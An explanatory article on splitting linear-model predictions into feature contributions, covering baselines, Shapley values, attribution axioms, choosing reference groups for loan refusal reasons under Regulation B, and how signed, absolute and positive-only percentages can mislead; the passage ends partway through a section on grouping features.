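# Feature contributions in linear models: what value times weight shows, and where the percentages mislead

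## What is a feature's contribution to a linear prediction?

A linear model is a formula that predicts one quantity from several others. It multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results. Statisticians have fitted such formulas since the nineteenth century, lenders use them to score loan applications, and neural networks contain many of them, because each unit begins by computing a weighted sum. Part of their appeal is that anyone who has the weights can split a prediction into one piece per input, called that input's *contribution*. Lenders, statisticians and AI researchers often present these contributions as percentages, which requires further choices.

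The vocabulary varies between fields. A *feature*, or input, is a quantity that the model takes in, such as the number of late payments on someone's record. Its *value* is the number it takes in one case; researchers who study neural networks say *activation*. The *weight* is the number by which the model multiplies that value. Training fixes the weight, which then stays the same for every case (statisticians say coefficient, or slope). The *intercept* is a constant that the model adds whatever the inputs are. Machine-learning texts often call it the bias, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give both names. With n features, weights w and values x, the whole model is

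prediction = intercept + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and the contribution of the first feature is simply w₁x₁. The split leaves no remainder, and it is as exact for a bad model as for a good one. Rousseeuw (2025), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, builds on this: the paper takes a prediction formula as given and studies what it does, without looking at the observed outcomes at all.

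### A loan application

Take an invented lender that scores applicants on three features:

risk score = −3 + 0.8 × late payments − 0.5 × years in job + 2.0 × prior default

The last feature is 1 for someone who has defaulted on a loan before and 0 for everyone else. Suppose an applicant has five late payments, four years in the current job and a prior default.

| | Value | Weight | Contribution |
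|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 5 | 0.8 | +4.0 |
| Years in job | 4 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Prior default | 1 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| Intercept | | | −3.0 |
| **Risk score** | | | **1.0** |

Prior default has the largest weight, but late payments make the largest contribution because the applicant has five of them. The intercept is the score of an applicant whose features are all zero, meaning a clean record and a first day in a new job. It isn't part of any feature's contribution, and here it is larger in magnitude than two of the three contributions.

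### From the score to a probability

A score of 1.0 is not a probability, and neither is a score of −3. The lender's formula is a logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, and its score is on the scale of *log-odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression* starts from a probability of 0.8. The odds are then 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 to 1, which makes the log-odds about 1.39. The logistic function leads back from a score z to a probability:

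probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score of 0 means even odds. The applicant's 1.0 comes to a default probability of 73%.

Teaching slides from the University of California, San Francisco explain that effects in a logistic regression model add on the log-odds scale and multiply on the odds scale. For the applicant, the intercept alone gives odds of about 0.05 to 1. The late payments multiply these odds by 55, the years in the job by 0.14 and the prior default by 7.4, giving odds of 2.7 to 1.

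On the probability scale, the contributions neither add nor multiply. The intercept alone gives a probability of 4.7%. If we add the features in the order of the table, the late payments raise the probability to 73%, the job lowers it to 27%, and the prior default raises it back to 73%, an increase of 46 percentage points. If we add the prior default first, it raises the probability from 4.7% to 27%, an increase of 22 points, although its contribution in log-odds is still 2.0. Anyone who reports that the prior default "added 46 points" has therefore chosen an order, perhaps without noticing. It is safer to leave the contributions in log-odds and convert only the total to a probability.

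### Why the product and not the weight

A feature's contribution depends on its value as well as its weight, so ranking features by weight can misrepresent how much each one contributes to a prediction. Jurafsky and Martin come close to such a ranking when they describe a weight as showing how important a feature is to the decision, but their own worked example shows its limits. The example classifies a short film review as positive or negative from six features. Negative words have a weight of −5.0 and positive words 2.5, so the review's two negative words contribute −10.0 and its three positive words +7.5. In absolute size, these two features rank first and second by both weight and contribution. The next largest contribution, +2.9, comes from the logarithm of the review's length, whose weight is only 0.7. An exclamation mark has a weight of 2.0 but contributes nothing, since the review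 has none. With the other terms, the score comes to 0.833, which gives a 70% probability that the review is positive.

A feature's weight also depends on its units. Suppose the lender starts recording time in the job in months instead of years. The applicant's value goes from 4 to 48 and the weight shrinks from −0.5 to about −0.042. Someone reading only the weights would think that employment had almost stopped mattering, but the product is still −2.0. In general, multiplying every value of a feature by a constant divides its weight by the same constant, so the product stays the same. Holgersson, Norman and Tavassoli (2013), in *In the quest for economic significance*, prove this for ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear model. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, calls the dependence on units the main disadvantage of raw weights, and gives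 the example of height, whose coefficient becomes a hundred times larger when the unit changes from centimetres to metres.

The product may still shift a little if the lender changes the units and refits the model with a method that penalises large weights. The invariance also covers only changes of scale. Moving a feature's zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, changes the product, and the intercept absorbs the difference. This suggests that "weight times value" contains a choice of baseline.

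The weight is still useful. Unlike the contribution, it shows how much the score would change if the feature went up by one unit. One more late payment adds 0.8 to any applicant's score.

### Level importance

The product was used in statistics before it was used to explain individual predictions. Grömping traces it to the political scientist Christopher Achen, who in 1982 distinguished several senses in which a variable can be important. One of them, *level importance*, is the weight times the feature's average value, or how much the feature contributes to the average level of the outcome. It is the contribution from the loan table, calculated for a case with average values. Achen also described theoretical importance, which the raw weight can measure if the units are natural, and dispersion importance, which concerns how much a feature spreads out the outcomes.

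Holgersson and colleagues arrived at level importance again three decades later (Grömping remarks that they "seem to have rediscovered the method"). They modelled the logarithm of the incomes of 3,037 working children in Mexican cities. The weight is 0.0103 per weekly hour of work and 0.000342 per unit of family income, roughly thirty times smaller. But the children worked about 43 hours a week on average, and average family income was about 1,257. Multiplying each weight by its feature's average gives nearly equal contributions, 0.44 and 0.43, to an average log income of 5.3.

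That does not settle which of the two matters more. Family income came first on every conventional measure the authors tried, but those measures all concern variation between children. Grömping thinks the choice of measure should depend on the research question, which seems right.

### Contributions against their spread

A feature's contribution to a single prediction is also hard to judge on its own. Molnar's *Visual Interpretation* uses a model of daily bicycle rentals in which one feature counts the days since the start of 2011. Its weight is 4.93, so its contribution climbs from zero to about 3,600 rentals by the end of 2012. Molnar's *Explain Individual Predictions* examines a cold day in the first week, for which the model predicts 1,571 rentals against an average of 4,504. The day count contributed about +25, which looks like a small increase until it is compared with the same feature's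 contributions on other days. It is close to the lowest of them, which helps to explain why the prediction is so low.

The usual measure of spread is the *standard deviation*, the square root of the *variance*. The variance is the average squared distance of the values from their mean. For the values 0, 2 and 4, the mean is 2, the variance is 8/3 and the standard deviation is about 1.6. Many statistical packages calculate the variance by dividing by one less than the number of values, which makes little difference in large datasets. The standard deviation of a contribution is the feature's standard deviation times the absolute value of its weight.

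Rousseeuw's predictions plot, first proposed in 2024, shows each feature's contributions across the dataset as a histogram along a vertical line. Rousseeuw first subtracts each feature's average contribution, so that every line centres on zero, and orders the lines from the widest spread to the narrowest. All the lines use the prediction's scale but are labelled in the features' original units, so a reader can find "2,000 kg" on the line for a car's weight and see its effect on predicted fuel use. A last line on the right shows the total. For a logistic model, this line is labelled with probabilities, which are unevenly spaced.

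One of the paper's examples predicts the horsepower of cars:

horsepower = 2.466 × top speed − 13.13 × length + 0.063 × displacement − 206.9

Length, in metres, has by far the largest weight, but cars do not differ much in length, so the standard deviation of its contribution is 5.8 horsepower. The standard deviation is 68.4 horsepower for the contribution of top speed and 91.8 for that of engine displacement, which has a tiny weight.

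To explain a single case, the plot marks that case's position on every line, in red if the contribution is above average and in blue if it is below. Rousseeuw does this for a German dataset of 1,000 loan applications, with a model that predicts success, so higher is better. The first applicant is a woman in her sixties who wants a small, short-term loan to buy a television. Every mark is red except the one for her high interest rate, and her predicted chance of success is above 90%. In an alternative "staircase" style, each line starts where the previous one ended, which shows how the contributions add up but makes the picture busier.

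Unlike the contributions themselves, their spreads do not simply add up, because the total also depends on how the contributions move together. The *covariance* of two quantities is the average product of their differences from their means. It is positive if they tend to be high at the same time, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the *correlation*, which has no units and lies between −1 and 1. The variance of a linear prediction is the sum of the variances of the contributions plus twice the covariance of every pair (Grömping, *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*). In the horsepower example, the three variances sum to about 13,100, while the variance of the prediction is about 22,300. The remaining 41% comes from covariance, mostly because fast cars tend to have large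 engines, and does not belong to any single feature.

### What the split does not claim

If the loan applicant had four late payments on record instead of five, the score would be 0.2 and the predicted default probability 55%. This follows with certainty from the formula, but the formula does not show whether removing a late payment from the record would make the applicant more likely to repay.

Rousseeuw's second applicant is a young man with a predicted success probability of 48%. By studying his own plot, he could learn to state a used car as the loan's purpose, ask for fewer months and have his mother fill in the form. The formula would then give 89%. Rousseeuw offers this as a reason for caution about publishing the whole equation. The example also shows that changing an input can change the prediction without changing the outcome, since writing a different purpose on the form does not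 make him more likely to repay the loan.

Even without gaming, the weights cannot show what causes what, because different causal relationships can produce the same regression. Grömping illustrates this with two diagrams, and the same point applies to lending. Suppose steady employment prevents defaults only because people with steady jobs pay on time. Once the model includes late payments, years in job gets a weight of zero and contributes nothing to anyone's score, even though helping people keep their jobs would prevent defaults. Suppose instead that late payments cause both job losses and defaults. The weight is still zero, but in this case helping people keep their jobs would not prevent defaults.

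A weight can also overstate a causal effect. The software library scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* fits a linear model to American wages from 1985 and finds a positive weight on years of education. But capable people may stay in school longer and would have earned more anyway, so subsidizing degrees could raise wages less than the weight suggests. *Regressions are commonly misinterpreted* (2016) objects even to the milder reading of a weight as the effect of one input with the others held constant, arguing that multiple regression does not work that way. That reading is fine as a description of the finished formula, but it can mislead as a description of the people in the data.

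In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn against using an explanation of a prediction to choose what to change in the world. Holgersson and colleagues do this when they conclude, from the near-equal contributions of 0.44 and 0.43, that policy makers who wanted to raise the average child's income would find family income just as important as working hours. The contributions show only that a 10% rise in either average would raise the *predicted* log income by about 0.04.

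## What is each contribution measured against?

On the January day in Molnar's bicycle data, the temperature was 1.6 °C and contributed +178 rentals to the prediction. The contribution is positive, even though near-freezing weather should discourage cycling, because it is measured against a slightly colder day at 0 °C. The reference point is 0 °C because the Celsius scale has its zero where water freezes, not because that temperature matters to cyclists.

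Molnar's *Example* gives a temperature weight of 110.7 rentals per degree Celsius and an intercept of 2,399.4, which is enough to rewrite the model for other temperature scales. In kelvins, the weight stays at 110.7 because a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius. But the kelvin scale starts 273.15 degrees lower, so the same temperature now contributes about 30,400 rentals, and the intercept falls by about 30,200 to keep the prediction the same.

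| Scale | Value | Weight | Contribution | Intercept | Contribution + intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 1.60 | 110.7 | 177.6 | 2,399.4 | 2,577.0 |
| Fahrenheit | 34.89 | 61.5 | 2,145.6 | 431.4 | 2,577.0 |
| Kelvin | 274.75 | 110.7 | 30,415.3 | −27,838.3 | 2,577.0 |

The other features bring 2,577 down to the prediction of 1,571, whichever scale the model uses. The choice of scale doesn't change the prediction for any other day in the data either. Yet when temperature is in kelvin, its contribution is nineteen times the whole prediction.

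The invented lender could run into the same problem. Suppose it stores the year each applicant started their current job instead of the number of years since. In 2026, four years in the job becomes a start year of 2022. The weight changes from −0.5 to +0.5, because a later start means less time in the job, and the contribution goes from −2.0 to +1,011. The intercept drops from −3 to −1,016, and the applicant's score is still 1.0.

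Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, call weight times value a reasonable way to explain a linear prediction, but point out that it implicitly compares each value with zero. This is easy to miss when zero is a meaningful value. If zero means a clean record, a lender might well want to compare applicants with it, but if zero means the first day in a job, it is a less obvious choice.

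### Weight times distance

A more general formula states the comparison openly:

contribution = weight × (value − baseline)

The *baseline* is a reference value for the feature, and setting it to zero gives back the plain product. To see what happens to the rest of the model, split each term wx into wb + w(x − b), where b is the baseline, and collect the wb terms with the intercept:

prediction = (intercept + w₁b₁ + … + wₙbₙ) + w₁(x₁ − b₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − bₙ)

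The bracket is the model's prediction for a case whose features are all at their baselines. The contributions therefore add up to the prediction for the case in question minus the prediction for the baseline case. With baselines of zero, the bracket is the intercept, which is why the loan applicant's contributions came to 4.0 when the score was 1.0.

Contributions in this form don't depend on the temperature scale, as long as the baseline is converted too. If the average temperature in the bicycle data were 15 °C, the January temperature would contribute 110.7 × (1.6 − 15), or about −1,480 rentals, relative to that average. The contribution is negative, as one would expect for cold weather. In kelvin, both temperatures are 273.15 higher, so the difference between them is the same. In Fahrenheit, the difference is multiplied by 1.8 and the weight is divided by 1.8, so their product is the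 same.

If each feature's baseline is its average in the data, the result is a *centred contribution*. The centred contributions for the January day must add up to −2,933, which is its prediction of 1,571 minus the average of 4,504.

A feature at its baseline contributes nothing, however large its weight. Chen and colleagues note that, for images, a method that uses a single baseline cannot give any credit to pixels that match it. A black object gets no credit if the baseline is a black picture, even if the model recognised the object by its colour. So a contribution of zero can mean that the model ignores the feature, or only that the case has a typical value for it.

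Researchers have tried many baselines, including zeros, averages and random values from a uniform distribution. Chen and colleagues observe that the choice heavily influences the results and that a truly neutral baseline may not exist. Averages can also describe an applicant who could not exist. For example, if one applicant in ten has defaulted before, the average applicant has a tenth of a prior default.

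We could also compare the example applicant with real people, one at a time. The prior default contributes 2.0 when the comparison is with one of the nine in ten people who have never defaulted, and nothing when it is with one of the one in ten who have. These comparisons average 1.8, which is what the formula gives for a baseline of 0.1. In a linear model, comparing the applicant with an imaginary average person therefore gives the same result as averaging the comparisons with real people. In other models the two results can differ, because the prediction for an average case can differ from the average prediction.

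### The Shapley value

Averaging over comparisons is also the idea behind the *Shapley value*, a popular way to explain models of all kinds. It comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who earned it. Chen and colleagues introduce it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. An employee's Shapley value is the average amount by which profit rises when that employee joins, taken over every group of colleagues who might already be there:

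Shapley value of i = sum over all groups S without i of: |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here v is the profit, n is the number of employees and |S| is the size of the group. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the probability that exactly the group S has arrived before employee i, if everyone arrives in random order.

When the Shapley value explains a prediction, the features are the players and v is the model's output. The model cannot run with inputs missing, so any missing feature needs a substitute value. The *marginal* Shapley value takes substitutes from a reference group, without regard to the known features, and averages the resulting predictions. The *conditional* Shapley value infers the missing features from the known ones.

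Take the loan applicant's prior default, with a reference group that averages three late payments, four years in the job and 0.1 prior defaults. There are four possible groups of features that the lender might already know:

| Already known | Average score before | Average score after adding prior default | Increase | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 | 1/3 |
| Late payments | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1/6 |
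| Years in job | −2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 | 1/6 |
| Both | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1/3 |

The increase is 1.8 every time, and it is not hard to show why. Averaging a sum gives the sum of the averages, and the weights are constants. So if μ stands for a feature's average in the reference group, the average prediction with only the features in S known is

v(S) = intercept + (sum of wx over the known features) + (sum of wμ over the missing features)

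Now add feature i to the known ones. Its term changes from wᵢμᵢ to wᵢxᵢ. All the other terms stay as they were and cancel in the subtraction:

v(S with i) − v(S) = wᵢxᵢ − wᵢμᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

The right-hand side does not contain S, so the increase is the same whichever features the lender already knew. The Shapley value is an average of these identical increases, so it equals wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the centred contribution.

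For a linear model, the calculation takes only one subtraction and one multiplication per feature. A direct calculation for a model with 31 features would have to consider over a billion groups for each feature, because the number of groups doubles with every feature added. Correlations among the features don't matter, because the result depends only on the average of each.

Averaging over the orders in which features are added does matter once the score is converted to a probability. With zeros as the baseline, the applicant's prior default raised the probability of default by 22 percentage points if it was added first and by 46 if it was added last. The average over all orders is 27 points. This average doesn't depend on an arbitrary order, but unlike the 2.0 in log-odds, it does depend on the applicant's other features.

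The derivation works for any reference group, but Chen and colleagues stress that the choice of group changes what the contributions explain. In a model of mortality, comparing an older man with other older men would help explain why his risk differs from theirs, and the contribution of his age would probably be small. If the reference group were the whole population, his age could easily make the largest contribution.

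### What the axioms require

Another way to justify a method is to start from *axioms*, properties that any reasonable split should have, and work out which methods satisfy them. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, study three common axioms. *Completeness* requires the contributions to add up to the prediction minus the prediction for a chosen baseline case. *Sensitivity* requires a contribution of zero for any feature that never affects the model's output. *Linearity* requires that if one model is a weighted sum of others, its contributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

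These axioms leave only one way to assign contributions in a linear model. The lender's formula is the sum of the intercept and three small models with one feature each, such as 0.8 × late payments. No feature affects the intercept, so by sensitivity they all get zero for it. The small model for late payments doesn't use the other two features, so they get zero there too. By completeness, late payments must then receive the whole difference, 0.8 × (value − baseline). The same reasoning applies to the other two small models. Linearity lets us add the results, so every feature gets its weight times its difference from the baseline.

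According to a lemma by Taimeskhanov and Garreau, the result for a linear model is exactly weight times value only if the baseline is zero. Their description of the result as exactly *Gradient × Input* is therefore correct only with that baseline, because this method multiplies each value by the model's slope at that point, which for a linear model is the weight.

The baseline also can't be avoided by requiring the contributions to add up to the prediction itself. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove this with a model that always outputs the same number, say 5. Its features have no effect, so sensitivity gives them all zero, yet they would have to add up to 5. The lender's intercept of −3 causes the same problem on a smaller scale, because it doesn't belong to any feature.

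The axioms do not help to choose the baseline, which completeness takes as given. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also consider them too restrictive in general and keep only linearity in their own framework, where one choice of settings makes a feature's attribution in a linear model the weight alone. They list another axiom from the literature under which a feature's overall importance in a linear model must be its squared weight. The argument for weight times distance will therefore persuade people who already want to divide up the difference between two predictions, which is natural if they are asking why one person's score is worse than another's.

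### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders face this question when they refuse a credit application, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B and publishes an official commentary on the regulation.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable methods for selecting the reasons for a decision based on a credit score. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. In both cases, the reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. Other methods are acceptable if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either method.

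The CFPB issued two rules amending Regulation B in 2026, but neither concerns this choice. The April rule, effective July 21, covers disparate impact (unequal effects of policies that look neutral), the discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programs, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress. The May rule mainly narrows the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans, according to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

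For a linear score, both methods in the commentary give centred contributions. An applicant's score on a factor is the weight times the value, and the average score on that factor is the weight times the average value, so the difference is the weight times the value's distance from the average. The only remaining choice is which group's average to use.

Some lenders compare the applicant with the highest score that the model allows, rather than with either average. They look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that score. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit developed through discussions with a group of banks, describes this approach.

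To try all three baselines on the running applicant, suppose that borderline approvals average two late payments, five years in the job and no prior defaults. The average over all applicants is, as before, three late payments, four years in the job and 0.1 prior defaults. The best possible values are no late payments, 20 years in the job and no prior defaults, if the lender's formula stops counting years at 20. The invented score measures risk, so the reasons are the features that push it furthest *above* the baseline.

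| | All applicants | Borderline approvals | Best values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.6 | **2.4** | 4.0 |
| Years in job | 0 | 0.5 | **8.0** |
| Prior default | **1.8** | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 3.4 | 4.9 | 14.0 |
| Score at the baseline | −2.4 | −3.9 | −13.0 |

The top reason differs in each column, although the model, the applicant and the score of 1.0 are the same. Four years in the job contributes nothing when measured against the average applicant, but more than all the other features combined when measured against the best values. In the plain weight-times-value split, it counted in the applicant's favour.

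Changing the reference group shifts a feature's contribution by the same amount for every applicant. Moving from all applicants to borderline approvals, for example, adds 0.8 to the contribution from late payments, 0.5 to that from years in the job and 0.2 to that from a prior default. A lender can therefore work out which reasons a reference group will make more prominent before anyone applies.

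How much the choice of reference group affects the applicant's letter depends on the number of features. The CFPB's commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the invented model has only three features. All three would appear in the letter if the lender measured contributions against borderline approvals or the best values, but years in the job would drop out if it measured them against all applicants. In a model with dozens of features, changing the reference group could replace many of the listed reasons. Contributions don't determine what the lender must disclose for automatic refusals. If it turned down everyone with a prior default, it would have to disclose that factor whatever the contributions were.

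### Choosing a reference group

Most refused applicants would want to know what separated them from people who got the loan, and borderline approvals seem the best comparison for answering that. Their average score is close to the pass mark, so the contributions add up to roughly the amount by which the applicant missed it. However, the comparison changes with the lender's policy. If the lender became stricter and borderline approvals came to average ten years in the job, with the other averages unchanged, years in the job would contribute 3.0 and replace late payments as the main reason for refusal, even though the applicant had done nothing differently.

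Comparing someone with all applicants explains why they are riskier than usual, which is not quite the same as why they were refused. In the example, the average applicant scores −2.4, well above the −3.9 of borderline approvals, so this lender would refuse them too. Someone with exactly average values would have three contributions of zero, so the comparison would not explain the refusal. The problem is worst for selective lenders, whose typical applicant is far from approval.

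The comparison with the best values shows where the applicant lost the most points. According to FinRegLab, its advantage is that lenders don't need to adjust it when they change the pass mark in response to the economy or to competitors. But it favours features with a wide range of possible scores, regardless of what is unusual about the applicant. In the example, someone with four years in the job would need more than ten late payments before late payments became the top reason. Lenders would tell most applicants that the problem was their time in the job, including many whose time was ordinary. It is also unclear whether such a list of reasons would be "substantially similar" to one based on either average, though the two averages can also produce different lists.

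In practice, many lenders compare refused applicants with approved ones. FinRegLab describes this in the context of machine-learning models, which lenders often explain with SHAP, a software library that estimates Shapley values. Many SHAP tools take their reference sample from the data used to develop the model, unless the user supplies another. Many lenders override this default because the notices are supposed to explain why an application failed. Others use everyone who applies, known as the "through the door" population. Approved applicants as a whole include people who passed easily, so a refused applicant will usually look worse beside them than beside the borderline approvals in the CFPB's commentary.

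Even after a lender has chosen a comparison group, the group's averages can decide a close ranking. Measured against all applicants, the prior default contributes 1.8 and late payments contribute 1.6. If the average number of late payments were 2.7 instead of 3, late payments would contribute 1.84 and rank first. A difference of that size could come from a small sample or a change in who applies. The CFPB allows lenders to calculate the averages either while developing a scoring system or while using it, so two lenders with the same formula could legitimately rank the two features differently.

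The baseline also matters when lenders check their reasons. FinRegLab outlines a test in which the lender takes the features behind a stated reason, replaces their values with those of an applicant chosen at random from among the best, and recalculates the score. Changing the features behind the stated reasons should improve the score more than changing those behind lower-ranked ones. For a linear model, the average improvement is the contribution measured against the best applicants. Suppose they average 15 years in the job, with no late payments or prior defaults. The test would then improve the running applicant's score by 5.5 for years in the job, 4.0 for late payments and 2.0 for the prior default. A lender that had ranked the reasons against borderline approvals, with years in the job last, might mistake the difference in baseline for a fault in its method.

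The applicant can't tell which baseline the lender used. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. A letter that gives "years in job" as a reason would therefore read the same whether the lender measured the applicant as one year short of the borderline approvals or sixteen years short of the maximum.

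## How are contributions turned into percentages?

A refusal letter only has to put its reasons in order. A lender that wants to write "late payments made up half of the score" also has to decide what counts as the whole. Three rules are common. With contributions c₁ to cₙ, they are

signed share of feature i = cᵢ / (c₁ + … + cₙ)

absolute share of feature i = |cᵢ| / (|c₁| + … + |cₙ|)

positive-only share of feature i = cᵢ / (sum of the positive contributions), or zero if cᵢ is negative

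The vertical bars mean the size of a number without its sign. With a baseline of zero, the loan applicant's contributions were 4.0 from late payments, −2.0 from years in job and 2.0 from the prior default. The denominator is 4.0 for signed shares, 8.0 for absolute shares and 6.0 for positive-only shares. Some people also count the intercept of −3 as a contribution, which lowers the signed denominator to 1.0.

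| | Late payments | Years in job | Prior default | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 100% | −50% | 50% | |
| Signed, with intercept | 400% | −200% | 200% | −300% |
| Absolute | 50% | 25% | 25% | |
| Positive-only | 67% | 0% | 33% | |
| Absolute, centred contributions | 47% | 0% | 53% | |

Late payments account for anywhere from 47% to 400% of the same score. The last row uses a different baseline from the others. Its centred contributions are 1.6, 0 and 1.8, so the prior default comes first.

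All three rules give the same percentages unless some contributions cancel others, which can't happen when none are negative. For example, the applicant's contributions measured against the best possible values were 4.0, 8.0 and 2.0, so the shares are 29%, 57% and 14% under all three rules.

### When the total is close to zero

Signed shares add up to 100%. When the total is positive, they also show which features raised the score and which lowered it. Their weakness is that the total, which is the denominator, can be tiny even when the contributions are large. The following table varies only the applicant's years in the job and leaves out the intercept.

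| Years in job | Total | Late payments | Years in job | Prior default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 100% | −50% | 50% |
| 11 | 0.5 | 800% | −1,100% | 400% |
| 12 | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| 13 | −0.5 | −800% | 1,300% | −400% |

Between 11 and 13 years, the predicted default probability falls modestly, from 7.6% to 2.9%. The share of late payments goes from 800% to −800%, even though their contribution stays at 4.0. The total is negative in the last row, which reverses the sign of every share, so a long time in the job has a large positive share even though it lowers the risk.

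*Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020) describes this reversal in a small network with four inputs. The input that lowered the sum most was ranked as the highest contributor because the sum was negative. The paper's remedy is to divide each contribution by the sum of the absolute values, which keeps its sign and gives −0.43, 0.28, 0.14 and −0.14. Dividing the same contributions by their signed sum would give about 300%, −200%, −100% and 100%.

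The same arithmetic also causes problems outside statistics. Thompson, in Urban Milwaukee, quotes the Wisconsin congressman Jim Sensenbrenner as saying that the country had created 18,000 jobs in a month and that half of them were in Wisconsin. But 18,000 was a net figure. Losses in some states offset gains in others, so several states could each have gained half that number, or even more than the total.

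Which applicants have a total near zero depends on what the total includes. Without the intercept, they are those who score about the same as someone whose features are all zero. With the intercept, they are those with a predicted probability near 50%, so the example applicant's total would reach zero after two more years in the job and the shares would become undefined. With centred contributions, they are those with a nearly average score. None of these groups is unusual. A lender that includes the intercept and approves or refuses at 50% would get its most extreme percentages for applicants near that cutoff.

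### Leaving out the signs

Absolute shares always lie between 0% and 100%, but they hide whether an input raised or lowered the score. A reader who sees that years in job made up 25% of a high risk score will probably conclude that the applicant's employment raised the risk, when it lowered it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, use absolute shares as an example of a split that adds up correctly but still misleads. If we multiply each share by the prediction, every input appears to support whatever the classifier decided, which they consider unrealistic for many classification problems.

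Absolute shares also hide how much the contributions cancel. For the applicant with 12 years in the job, the shares are 33%, 50% and 17%. They don't show that the three contributions add up to zero, which leaves the applicant with the same score as someone with a clean record on their first day at work.

Putting the signs back, as in the four-input example, solves much of this. The shares for the applicant in the running example become 50%, −25% and 25%. They add up to 50% instead of 100%, which shows that half of the total movement in the score cancelled out. For the applicant with 12 years in the job, the shares would add up to 0%. Signed shares are probably the best simple rule for a single prediction, though a pie chart can't display them.

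Positive-only shares leave out the evidence against the prediction. If the applicant had spent 20 years in the job, the score would be −7 and the default probability about 0.1%, but late payments would still have a share of 67% and the prior default 33%.

For some uses, this doesn't matter. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) compares models that match text with images to people's eye movements. The method gives each part of an image a contribution to the match, sets negative contributions to zero and scales the rest to add up to one. The result has to resemble a distribution of gazes, which has no negative values. The paper also tried rules that kept the negative values, but this one worked best. A loan applicant, however, might reasonably want to know what counted in their favour.

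### How many parts make up a prediction?

The choice of denominator matters much more when there are thousands of contributions. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a small language model with 46,080 components and split its score for a predicted word, or piece of a word, into one contribution per component. For each of 115 predictions, Oskin ranked the contributions and counted how many it took to reach 90% of the whole.

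| Denominator | Loan features needed for 90% | Language model components needed for 90% (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Net total | 1 | 53 |
| Positive contributions | 2 | 11,974 |
| Absolute contributions | 3 | 23,971 |

In the loan column, the number of features needed to reach the total depends on which total is used. Late payments alone reach the net total of 4.0. Reaching the sum of the positive contributions, 6.0, also takes the prior default, and reaching the sum of the absolute contributions, 8.0, takes all three features. Oskin's model has far more cancellation. The contributions against the predicted word were typically twenty times as large as the net total, and the median across 18 models was seven times.

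The choice of denominator affects the count much more than the 90% threshold does. In the five models where Oskin varied the threshold, raising it to 99% increased the net count by only 16% to 25%. Switching the denominator from the net total to absolute contributions multiplied the first model's count by 452.

Oskin argues that the net total is the right denominator because most of the opposing contributions come from the network's internal housekeeping rather than from evidence for a different word. That may be true, but the arithmetic alone can't establish it, because 53 components can reach 90% of the net total while the other 46,000 make large contributions that happen to cancel. A claim such as "50 components explain this prediction" therefore needs to include its denominator.

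### Merging and splitting features

Suppose the lender reports late payments and years in job together, under the heading "reliability". Their combined contribution is 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0, the same as the prior default's, so each now has an absolute share of 50%. Reported separately, the two features had shares of 50% and 25%, so merging them lowers their total share from 75% to 50%, even though the model and the applicant haven't changed.

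Splitting a feature can do the opposite. Years in the current job equal total years of work minus years worked before this job. Suppose the applicant has worked for 16 years, 12 of them elsewhere, and the lender stores those two numbers instead of years in the job. For the predictions to stay the same, their weights must be −0.5 and +0.5, so they contribute −8.0 and +6.0. The absolute contributions now add up to 20, and the share of late payments falls from 50% to 20%.

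Centring the contributions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the average applicant has worked for 14 years, 10 of them elsewhere, the two new features contribute −1.0 and +1.0. Late payments then have a centred absolute share of 30%, down from 47%.

Signed shares avoid this problem because they add up. The two reliability features have shares of 100% and −50% separately and 50% together. The underlying contributions also add up, and *Why Groups Matter* (2024) notes that a group's Shapley value can be calculated by adding those of its members. The inconsistency appears only when someone drops the signs, because the result then depends on whether they do so before or after adding.

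Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2026), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models*, recommend adding first. They work with additive models, a family that includes linear ones, and define a group's importance as

group importance = average over all cases of |sum of the group's contributions|

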